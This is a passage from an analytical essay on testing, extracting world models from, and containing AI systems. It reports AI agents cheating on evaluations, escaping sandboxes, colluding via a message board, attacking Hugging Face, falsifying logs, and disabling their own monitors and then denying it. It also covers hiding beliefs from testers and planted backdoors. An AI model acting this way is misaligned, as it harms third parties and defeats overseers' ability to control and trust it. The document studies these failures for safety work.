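| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 0.01 |

Thirty failures may be tolerable if each one is a rude email, but if a single failure could be a catastrophe, what matters is the chance of any failure at all. By the same equation, after *n* clean trials the bound still allows up to a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next *n* uses. If we instead start by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, the chance is about one half, which is still not reassuring.

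The trials also have to be independent. A thousand slight variations on one scenario are worth much less than a thousand different scenarios.

Above all, the bound applies only while the system and its situations stay the same. In an ordinary CoinRun level the coin is at the end, so an agent that reaches the end always gets it. A tester who watched the agent finish 1,000 such levels would never see it miss the coin and would calculate a bound of 0.3%, which would be correct for ordinary levels. When the coin was placed at random, the agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested failed to get it in 41% of levels, more than a hundred times the bound.

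### What testers take for granted

Language models are easier to test than a successor might be, partly because they take instructions. A tester can tell a language model what to do and what to leave alone, then check whether it complied. Nobody could tell a CoinRun agent to fetch the coin, so testers had to infer its goal from its movements. Inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its choices is a hard problem in itself.

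Testers also need to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is unable to pursue the right one. Shah and colleagues propose that an agent has the ability if it can learn the task quickly with a little extra training. This criterion is sensible, but testers can apply it only if they are allowed to retrain the system, which goes beyond watching what it does.

Instructions do not reliably prevent misgeneralisation, as one of their examples shows. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the computer asked the user for the missing values. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. Gopher still responded to 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, with "What's 6?"

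Tests also have to resemble use, and their length can matter. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples on a grid while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth having. When the team let it run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A 25-step test would have missed this. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. If a successor works unattended for months, an equivalent test might also take months.

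CoinRun agents were easy to test in one respect, because they did not know they were being tested. Shah and colleagues ask the reader to imagine two very capable systems, one that does what its designers intended and one that has some other goal but knows that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. The two behave identically in training and would also do so in any test that the second system recognised as a test, so passing even a thousand such tests would not help the developers tell which system they had.

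Finally, testing takes time, and Byrnes expects there to be very little. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a brain-like AI could go from knowing nothing to adult human ability in a couple of weeks of training, and that superintelligence may arrive while its developers are still exploring what they have built. A group with a long lead and good secrecy could deliberately slow down, but he thinks this would realistically gain months at best. He therefore wants people to work out sandbox test protocols before the new kind of AI looks relevant to anyone. If Greenblatt is right that weaker and more expensive versions will come first, testers can practise on them.

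### An agent that learns after the test

Byrnes also argues that tests could mislead even with plenty of time, because a brain-like AI would learn continuously and might later work out something it failed to understand during the test. He describes a superintelligence that happens to know nothing about cryptocurrency but, after a day of reading and experimenting, understands it better than any human expert. A test the day before would have accurately measured its knowledge without showing what it would understand a day later.

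A small experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how this can go wrong without any deception. They put an agent on a grid with ten trees and gave it a point for each tree it chopped. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent kept learning throughout, and the grid never reset. While the agent was clumsy, the grid stayed full of trees, and chopping better earned it more reward. Then it became good enough to clear the whole grid, and did so in most copies of the environment. It went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the team changed the rules so that an empty grid stayed empty, the agent never recovered.

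Any test run while the agent was still clumsy would have shown a harmless agent that was steadily getting better at its job. The agent's growing skill created the new situation, without any change to the reward function or the rules.

Developers can answer Byrnes by repeating the test, provided they do so more often than the agent's abilities change. With weekly tests, a skill that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average and a week at most. That delay would be fine for an agent that needs a year to master a new field, but much too long for one that needs a day. It would also be too long if, as with the trees, one lapse can do permanent damage.

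A better reply is to test what the agent can learn as well as what it already knows. Developers could copy the agent, give the copy a textbook and a week to study, then test and discard the copy. The working agent would not remember the test, so it could not learn to recognise the test. This brings behavioural evaluation close to Shah and colleagues' criterion of quick learning. However, each test would take at least as long as the learning, and developers would need one for every dangerous subject.

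More agents require more trials. If a thousand copies have diverged, bounding the failure rate of each one at 0.3% takes a million trials without a failure per inspection. Testing each copy once takes only a thousand trials, but it bounds only the average failure rate and could easily miss a single dangerous copy.

### The same limits in GPT-5.6 Sol

Behavioural tests already have problems with language models. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that OpenAI's model completes half the time. The test set has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

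METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

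| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer points out that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas an estimate of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating doesn't help, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

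METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge the latest in a long line of similar models. The first powerful successor to language models will not have a series of similar systems before it, so testers would have much less other evidence to use when a measurement fails.

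The evaluation also provides evidence on whether systems behave differently under test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or has learned to avoid detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

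For this evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against that reasoning. Such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. Testers of a planner might have no such record to read.

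## Recovering what an agent believes from the choices it makes

A planner may leave no written reasoning for testers to read, but its choices still depend partly on what it expects to happen. A person who carries an umbrella on a dry morning, for example, probably expects rain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that reliably reaches a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that outsiders can extract this model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's design or training, which makes it the strongest formal case for methods that don't depend on architecture.

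### What the theorem assumes and proves

Richens and colleagues use the same loop of states and actions as the Shanghai team's account of world models, and write *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) for the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. They assume that the number of states is finite, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as any approximation *P̂* of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

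Testers give the agent a goal, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or eventually. They can chain *n* such goals in a fixed order, and the combined goal then has *depth* *n*. They can also offer alternatives and count completing any one of them as success. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

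The agent can be imperfect, but on every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The theorem covers every agent that meets this standard for some depth *n* greater than 1 and chooses without randomness. The agent's policy, the rule that turns its history and its goal into an action, then fully determines a model of the environment whose errors satisfy

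|*P̂*ₛₛ′(*a*) − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)| ≤ √[ 2*P*ₛₛ′(*a*)(1 − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The model gets more accurate as the agent fails less often or manages longer goals. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes the model. The agent may not use the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

### Reading a probability off a change of mind

Suppose testers want to find out how likely a robot thinks it is that pushing a sticky door will open it. The true probability is 0.3.

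1. The testers pick a number of attempts, say ten, and a threshold *k*, starting at 0.
2. They give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can start with a push and then, over ten separate attempts, have the door open at most *k* times. Or it can start with a beep and then have the door open more than *k* times in ten attempts.
3. They record only the robot's first action, because a push or a beep commits it to one of the alternatives.
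4. They raise *k* by one and ask again, until the robot switches from the beep to the push.
5. If it switches at *k*\*, they estimate the probability as (*k*\* − ½)/10.

The method works because the robot has to judge which alternative is more likely. In ten attempts, the door opens at most twice with a probability of 38% and at most three times with a probability of 65%. The best possible robot therefore beeps while *k* is 2 or less and pushes when *k* reaches 3, which gives an estimate of 0.25, off by 0.05. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35.

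Each attempt adds two steps to the goal: returning to the door to push it, and getting the required result. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, counting the initial push or beep.

The testers don't need access to the robot's internals. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, usually fit their tools to one network's activations and may have to refit them when its weights change.

No similar method works on an agent that optimizes only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices reveal nothing about any single probability. The choices are compatible with any value, because all actions might have the same effects, and then every choice would be equally good.

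### How large the error can be

For the sticky door, the numerator in the error bound is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. At depth 21 with a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error is √(0.42/(20 × 0.9)), or about 0.15.

| Failure rate | Depth 21 (10 attempts) | Depth 201 (100 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate on the long goals reveals the probability about as precisely as one with nine tenths of the best possible rate on the short goals. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that even an agent that usually fails at long tasks must have learned a lot about its environment.

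The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the door had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling on someone, the error bound at depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 would be 0.0033, more than three times the probability. The agent could treat the accident as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true probability, testers would need an agent with the same failure rate on goals about 222,000 steps deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions, but many of the accidents that safety researchers worry about are rare.

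### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state, so the possible outcomes had an average probability of at least 0.2. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length, and queried them at depths from 10 to 600.

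The mean error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents at depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced at depth 200 and above. Greater depth hardly reduced the error for the least experienced agents. It was still 0.155 at depth 600, because longer questions cannot reveal knowledge that an agent does not have.

Every group of agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. This is encouraging because no real agent will be competent at everything.

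However, these agents were built to be model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and calculated its answers from those estimates. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a world model that the designers put there, but it is no evidence that other agents acquire one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with agents that had no explicit world model. These agents had learned action values, estimates of the total reward that will follow from each action. An action's value should equal the reward in the next state plus that state's discounted value, averaged over the states the action may lead to. A learner normally uses experience of the environment to find values that satisfy this equation. Letcher and colleagues instead keep the values fixed and search for the transition probabilities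 that satisfy it.

With only one goal, several world models may fit. In a maze, an action's value can reveal how far the next square is from the goal without revealing which square it is. Each additional goal adds another equation that the model must satisfy. In a grid world called FourRooms, one goal was enough to recover a nearly perfect model when moves had predictable results, four when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent might be teleported. Across agents, performance and the accuracy of the hidden model had a rank correlation of 0.98.

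This is better evidence that capable agents learn world models whether or not anyone designs them to. But the method needs the agent's action values and reward functions, so it works for only one family of designs, and testers would have to look inside the agent.

### Agents that are good at only some things

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no imperfect agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on goals of unlimited depth, because small shortfalls multiply. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of success at each step has less than 1% of the best possible chance over 500 steps. If they are right, testers cannot get an arbitrarily accurate model just by testing the agent on deeper goals.

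Their proof covers only agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal, without remembering their past actions. But an agent in the procedure may need to remember whether it has already made its opening move. The original proof also requires the agent to be competent on only a small set of goals, about as many as there are thresholds to try. A tester who wants a guarantee still has to find out which goals the agent is competent on.

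Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. Their error bound is tighter than the original when the failure rate is low. In one comparison at depth 100, it was 0.67% instead of 5.31%. They also tried the method in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

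To certify a transition, though, testers must already know its true probability, from a simulator or from records. This requirement is reasonable for a warehouse robot, but it undermines Richens and colleagues' more ambitious suggestion of extracting world models from agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do.

Lu and colleagues also show why testers cannot skip this check. However badly an agent performs, testers can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour would be competent. A robot that keeps walking into a wall might believe the wall is a door, or it might have a faulty planner.

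The same ambiguity affects any attempt to recover false beliefs. Strictly, the theorem recovers the true probabilities, which a competent agent must have learned. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure will return the agent's own beliefs, true or false, if the agent's choices are nearly optimal for the world it believes it is in. Outsiders would have to assume that this condition holds without verifying it.

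### Random choices and hidden facts

The original theorem requires an agent that never randomises and observes its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions, but agents that randomise must have a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about its beliefs.

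The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. Cifuentes calls it "somewhat counterintuitive", because it applies even to an agent that cannot tell any two states apart. He explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent moving at random will eventually complete the required number of attempts. The agent needs the probability only to choose its first action. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can succeed without finding out that it has.

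If testers instead state the goals in terms of what the agent can observe, a perfect agent may know nothing about the hidden states. A time penalty might also invalidate the result. For a household robot, the hidden states include what its owner is thinking and whether anyone is watching, and the theorem offers little assurance about those.

### Beliefs without aims

The procedure reveals what an agent expects to happen, but not what it is trying to achieve. The testers choose the goal, and the proof assumes that the agent pursues it.

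Suppose a robot can go through either of two doors and picks the left one. If it values what is behind each door equally, the choice shows that it thinks the left door is more likely to open. If it thinks both are equally likely to open, the choice shows that it prefers what is behind the left one. An observer who knows neither its beliefs nor its preferences cannot tell which explanation is right. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the general result that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour alone, even in principle. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning start from a known world model and infer the goal, the reverse of what Richens and colleagues do.

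Even a perfect copy of an agent's world model would not reveal the agent's goals. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and found that agents with goals about speed had nearly the same world model as agents with goals about position.

Testers might learn that the household agent that earns reward when a camera detects a pleased owner expects tampering with the camera to earn it reward. That would be useful to know, since an agent without this belief is unlikely to tamper on purpose. But a trustworthy agent that understood cameras would have the same belief, just as a good security guard knows how a burglar would get in.

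### What the testers need from the agent

The agent also has to accept the testers' goals. Nobody could give a CoinRun agent a new goal, and a brain-like AGI with its own drives would have to be willing to cooperate. A planner that takes its objective from its designers fits the theorem much better, but it already has an explicit world model, which its developers could query directly.

The number of questions also grows quickly with the size of the environment. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 attempts per goal, testers who halve the range of thresholds each time need about seven questions for each probability, or 14,000 in total. A home described by just 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and with five actions it has more than five trillion probabilities. Testers could ask about only the few that matter most, but they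 would have to know which ones those are.

Dishonesty is a harder problem. Suppose an agent knows that a certain command disables its monitoring 30% of the time and wants to hide this. When the testers ask it to choose between the command never working in ten attempts and working at least once, it picks "never", and they record a probability of zero. That outcome has only a 3% chance, so the agent would almost certainly fail if the testers made it carry out its choice. But they would have to let it run the command ten times, and then they could count the results without asking what it believes. They could check its honesty with questions they already know the answers to, but a capable agent might work out which questions those are and lie only on the others.

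## Containment and security: the agent breakouts of 2026

Developers who cannot find out what an agent believes or wants can still limit what it is able to do. Whatever its design, an AI is a program running on a computer, and security engineers have spent decades learning to restrict programs. Without knowing what a program computes, they can isolate it on a machine with no connection to other systems, or limit which files and accounts it can use and log every connection it opens. They can also protect the weights, which are a file that a thief could copy.

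Black-box control rests on the same fact, since any AI that does useful work on a computer has inputs, outputs and permissions.

Security therefore looks like the hedge that would carry over best to other architectures. The breakouts of 2026 are the best evidence so far of how well it works against capable agents, although all those agents were language models.

### What should have contained OpenAI's agents

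In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability.

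OpenAI therefore relied mainly on isolation. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted contact with the other agents. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server that supplied copies of public packages. The sandboxes shared this server, which could reach the internet.

The test itself added pressure because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and at least some of these were impossible. The same 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

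### How the breach unfolded

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another on the package server, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders of incident response did not learn how much they mattered |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
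| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the server offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet by a new route, set up a new message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19 and 20 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

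The agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The count of agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board.

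Some agents recognised that attacking another company went beyond their task and joined in anyway, while a few refused. According to METR, the attacking agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack was unnecessary.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems triggered the alert on 19 July, which had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. A day later, staff found login credentials among the agents' files and discovered that Hugging Face had replaced some of them after the break-in. By then, twelve days had passed since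 the agents regained access to the internet.

OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring worked better than this delay suggests. It raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, both before the attack on Hugging Face, and neither alert depended on the agents being language models. The failure was mostly in how people interpreted the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. An organisation could underestimate a planner's first break-in just as easily as a chatbot's.

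### Which of the remedies would carry over

OpenAI paused some of its training and rebuilt much of its research security. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network isolation, and may not reach the internet even indirectly. OpenAI is also using its own models to attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses, and is building tools that can stop a whole class of tests at once. All of these measures would work on a planner or a brain-like learner as well as on a language model.

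The other main remedy, monitoring a model's written reasoning, would not work on a successor that reasons in abstract representations, because the monitors would have no text to read. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. It says the present version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be somewhat flattering, because OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

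The investigation depended on language too. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and a message board written in something close to English. Even so, they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. If a thousand planners had exchanged lists of numbers, investigators might have learned from network logs what the planners did, but they would have had much more trouble finding out why.

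Logs are useful only if the AI cannot alter them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both could be correct if the transcripts and those logs were separate records. Keeping a record that the agent cannot write to is good practice for any architecture.

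OpenAI's later incidents suggest that this is harder than it sounds. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October, agents on two internal coding jobs switched off or removed safety monitoring, and one of them then denied it. In both cases, the agent could change the software that monitored it. OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

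In September, another agent got online from a training sandbox. OpenAI stopped it in two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*), compared with the twelve days in July. That is still slow given how quickly agents can act. In July, over 50 of them found the message board within a few hours of its first message.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations while working in a testing partner's environment. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that one model downloaded user data from a business with a name similar to its fictional target's, and then deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth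 incident by September.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three incidents to a misconfiguration that left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of it. Their instructions described a simulation. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos 5 recognised its action would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

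The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, if each incident was a single run. At that rate, 1,000 tests would have a 98% chance of showing no incident. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Containment has to work when a system has passed its tests and still does something dangerous.

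### Bad sandboxes or capable agents

LeCun told Fortune that the incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. He thinks many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. If he is right, the remedy is better engineering, which would also help contain a successor to language models, since a well-built sandbox does not depend on what runs inside it.

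Anthropic's incidents fit this account well, because someone had left a connection open. Much of OpenAI's case fits too, because the sandboxes shared one server and one set of credentials, the best monitors were not running, and staff let the tests continue after an alert.

Other facts suggest instead that a capable and persistent agent will find whatever gap remains, so the same sandbox becomes less secure as agents improve. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then fixed the routes it had found, and the agents found another within about a day of the restart. They were also more likely to probe the sandbox the longer they worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in another long-running model, whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted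 actions. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, distinguishes the configuration errors from the exploited flaws but concludes from both that a sufficiently capable agent may find any path that exists.

Suppose a sandbox has two independent layers of protection, and each agent has a 1% chance of getting through each one. A single agent then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through both, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 separate agents does so is about 10%. If agents become three times as likely to get through each layer, that chance rises to 59%. If they share what they learn, one agent can solve the first layer and another the second, which raises the chance above 99.9% even at the original 1% per layer. The message board therefore made the layers much less effective than they would have been against isolated agents.

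Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees with LeCun about the immediate cause. LeCun says the agents did what their developers asked, and Russell says they broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had asked them to do well in an exam. But Russell considers the episode a significant loss of control and thinks similar events could occur in financial markets. They disagree about whether engineers can keep closing gaps faster than agents find them.

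The July breach and the later incidents do not settle this question. The September escape shows that the first round of repairs was not enough, but OpenAI was still upgrading parts of its infrastructure in late August. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted an average of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. An 8% increase during a month of heavy publicity is weak evidence that containment is failing more often.

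LeCun is probably right that each gap was avoidable. A sandbox with no connections would have prevented the July breach, but its agents could not have installed software. Every connection that makes an agent more useful is also another possible way out, and developers will keep adding connections. Sutton's kind of agent would need more of them than most because it learns by interacting with the world.

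A successor might also have the same reasons to break out. OpenAI attributes the July behaviour partly to *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. It notes that reward hacking is much older than language models, giving the example of a game-playing agent that kept hitting the same targets in a boat race instead of finishing the course. An agent trained entirely by reward would have at least as much incentive to look for shortcuts.

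A successor to language models might at first be worse at finding security flaws in its sandbox. Language models learn about software from text and code, while a planner trained on video of kitchens and warehouses would know nothing about package servers. The same sandbox might therefore hold the planner for longer. However, a brain-like AGI could teach itself about software, and world models may have security flaws of their own.

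### Why training cost matters so much

Everything so far concerns developers trying to contain their own AI. Governments also want to keep dangerous systems away from thieves and from people who would not contain them. For that purpose, a successor's training cost matters more than its design.

If Byrnes is right that one consumer graphics card will be enough, tens of thousands of actors could train a successor. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it is running would then help a government only marginally. But if the first version is inefficient, as Greenblatt suggests, only a few very large organisations could afford one.

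The table compares these cases using the $13,000 and $200 million figures worked out earlier. The numbers of actors, the 1% risk and the security budget are illustrative.

| | Training costs $200 million | Training costs $13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors who build it | 5 | 20,000 |
| Chance of at least one serious security failure in a year, if each actor has a 1% chance | 5% | Practically certain, with about 200 failures expected |
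| Risk allowed per actor to keep the total at 5% | 1% | About 1 in 390,000 |
| A $1 million security budget, compared with the cost of training | 0.5% | 77 times as much |

With five actors, a government could inspect every site and help pay for its defences. With 20,000, each would have to be several thousand times more reliable to achieve the same overall safety. Each would also have to spend far more on security than on the AI, and some would not even try to meet that standard.

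Limits on computing power have the same problem. Suppose a law required a licence for any training run larger than a tenth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer without a licence could still legally use a hundred times the computing power that Byrnes's system needs. A limit low enough to cover that system would also apply to thousands of university departments and small companies.

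Cheap training also makes the method a more important secret than the weights. Weights that cost $200 million to train are worth stealing, so it makes sense to guard them closely. But if training costs $13,000, anyone who knows the method can produce their own weights. Byrnes thinks AGI will come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results, and he considers regulation of that activity too unlikely to be worth discussing.

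Training that needed only one computer would help containment in one respect. A careful developer could put the computer in a locked room and unplug its network cable, which is much easier than sealing a cluster of thousands of machines that share services. But this would contain only that developer's copy of the system.

In one intermediate case, a world-model planner might need a large cluster for training but then run on a small computer inside a robot. Limits on training would still work, but the weights would leave the data centre with every robot sold, so guarding the data centre would no longer protect them.

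If a successor needs large clusters at first, today's measures still apply until the cost falls. The cost would take about 14 years to fall from $200 million to $13,000 if it halved every year, and about four years if it fell tenfold every year.

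## Repeating language-model safety research on a successor

Instead of choosing either hedge, a safety team could keep studying language models and redo the work on the successor when it arrives. Most of the field will do this by default. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. If they are wrong, the value of their work depends on *transfer*, or how far a method or finding from one kind of AI applies to another.

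### The case for waiting

Safety research on language models could help with a successor in two ways. In direct transfer, researchers rerun their experiments on the successor and reuse their tools. In indirect transfer, trustworthy language models help people build, align and oversee the successor.

Many safety experiments could plausibly transfer directly because their procedures don't depend on architecture. In the auditing game, for example, a red team secretly trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and several blue teams try to discover the goal with different methods. Because the red team knows the goal, researchers can check which methods work. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. They could plant a hidden goal in a warehouse-planning system and play the same game. They could also put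 a successor in an environment where cheating earns reward and see whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere, or teach it something false and test how firmly it holds the belief.

Researchers often spend longer deciding which experiments are worth running than running them. They would already have made many of these decisions while working on language models, and coding agents could do much of the work of rerunning the experiments on a successor.

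The argument assumes that the successor is at least as capable as current language models but not wildly superhuman. A vastly more intelligent system might recognize the auditing game and behave however it liked. The argument also assumes that people can train the successor to do specific things, because otherwise they could not plant the fault.

Neither assumption is safe for every candidate. On Byrnes's account, a brain-like AGI might spend only days in the range between useful and superhuman. It would also keep learning, so a planted goal might change before the blue teams finished their work. In a planner that takes its objective from its designers, anyone can read the objective, so a red team would have to hide the fault in the world model, perhaps by making it predict that people will approve of things they would hate. Results from language models would be a poor guide to this somewhat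 different experiment.

Even an experiment that runs smoothly can mislead. A questionnaire that reliably identifies language models that flatter users might not predict the behavior of an agent that learned language late and for other reasons. Faults that researchers plant may also differ from those that arise naturally, and the difference could be larger in a new kind of AI than in a familiar one.

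### Tools that look inside the network

Researchers can already test part of the claim about tools, because some language models are not transformers. A transformer uses all the earlier text each time it predicts the next piece, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation this takes. Mamba and RWKV instead keep a memory of fixed size and update it after each piece. Both are recurrent networks, an older family, and Mamba's design is a *state-space model*.

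Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer tools on these models. The first was steering. They recorded the network's activations, its internal numbers while it processes text, on pairs of answers that did and did not show some behaviour, such as making up facts. Adding the average difference between the two to the activations should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. The second tool was the tuned lens, which translates each layer's activations into a guess at the next word. The guesses improved from layer to layer, much as they do in transformers.

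The last tool is the most relevant to safety. The team trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and correctly when Alice appeared. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that reads the right answer off the activations, using only easy questions with Alice. They tested whether it still found the right answer to hard questions with Bob, where the model's own output was wrong. They also built a detector meant to flag Bob questions as unusual from the activations. The table compares Mamba with a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. The probe and detector scores run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

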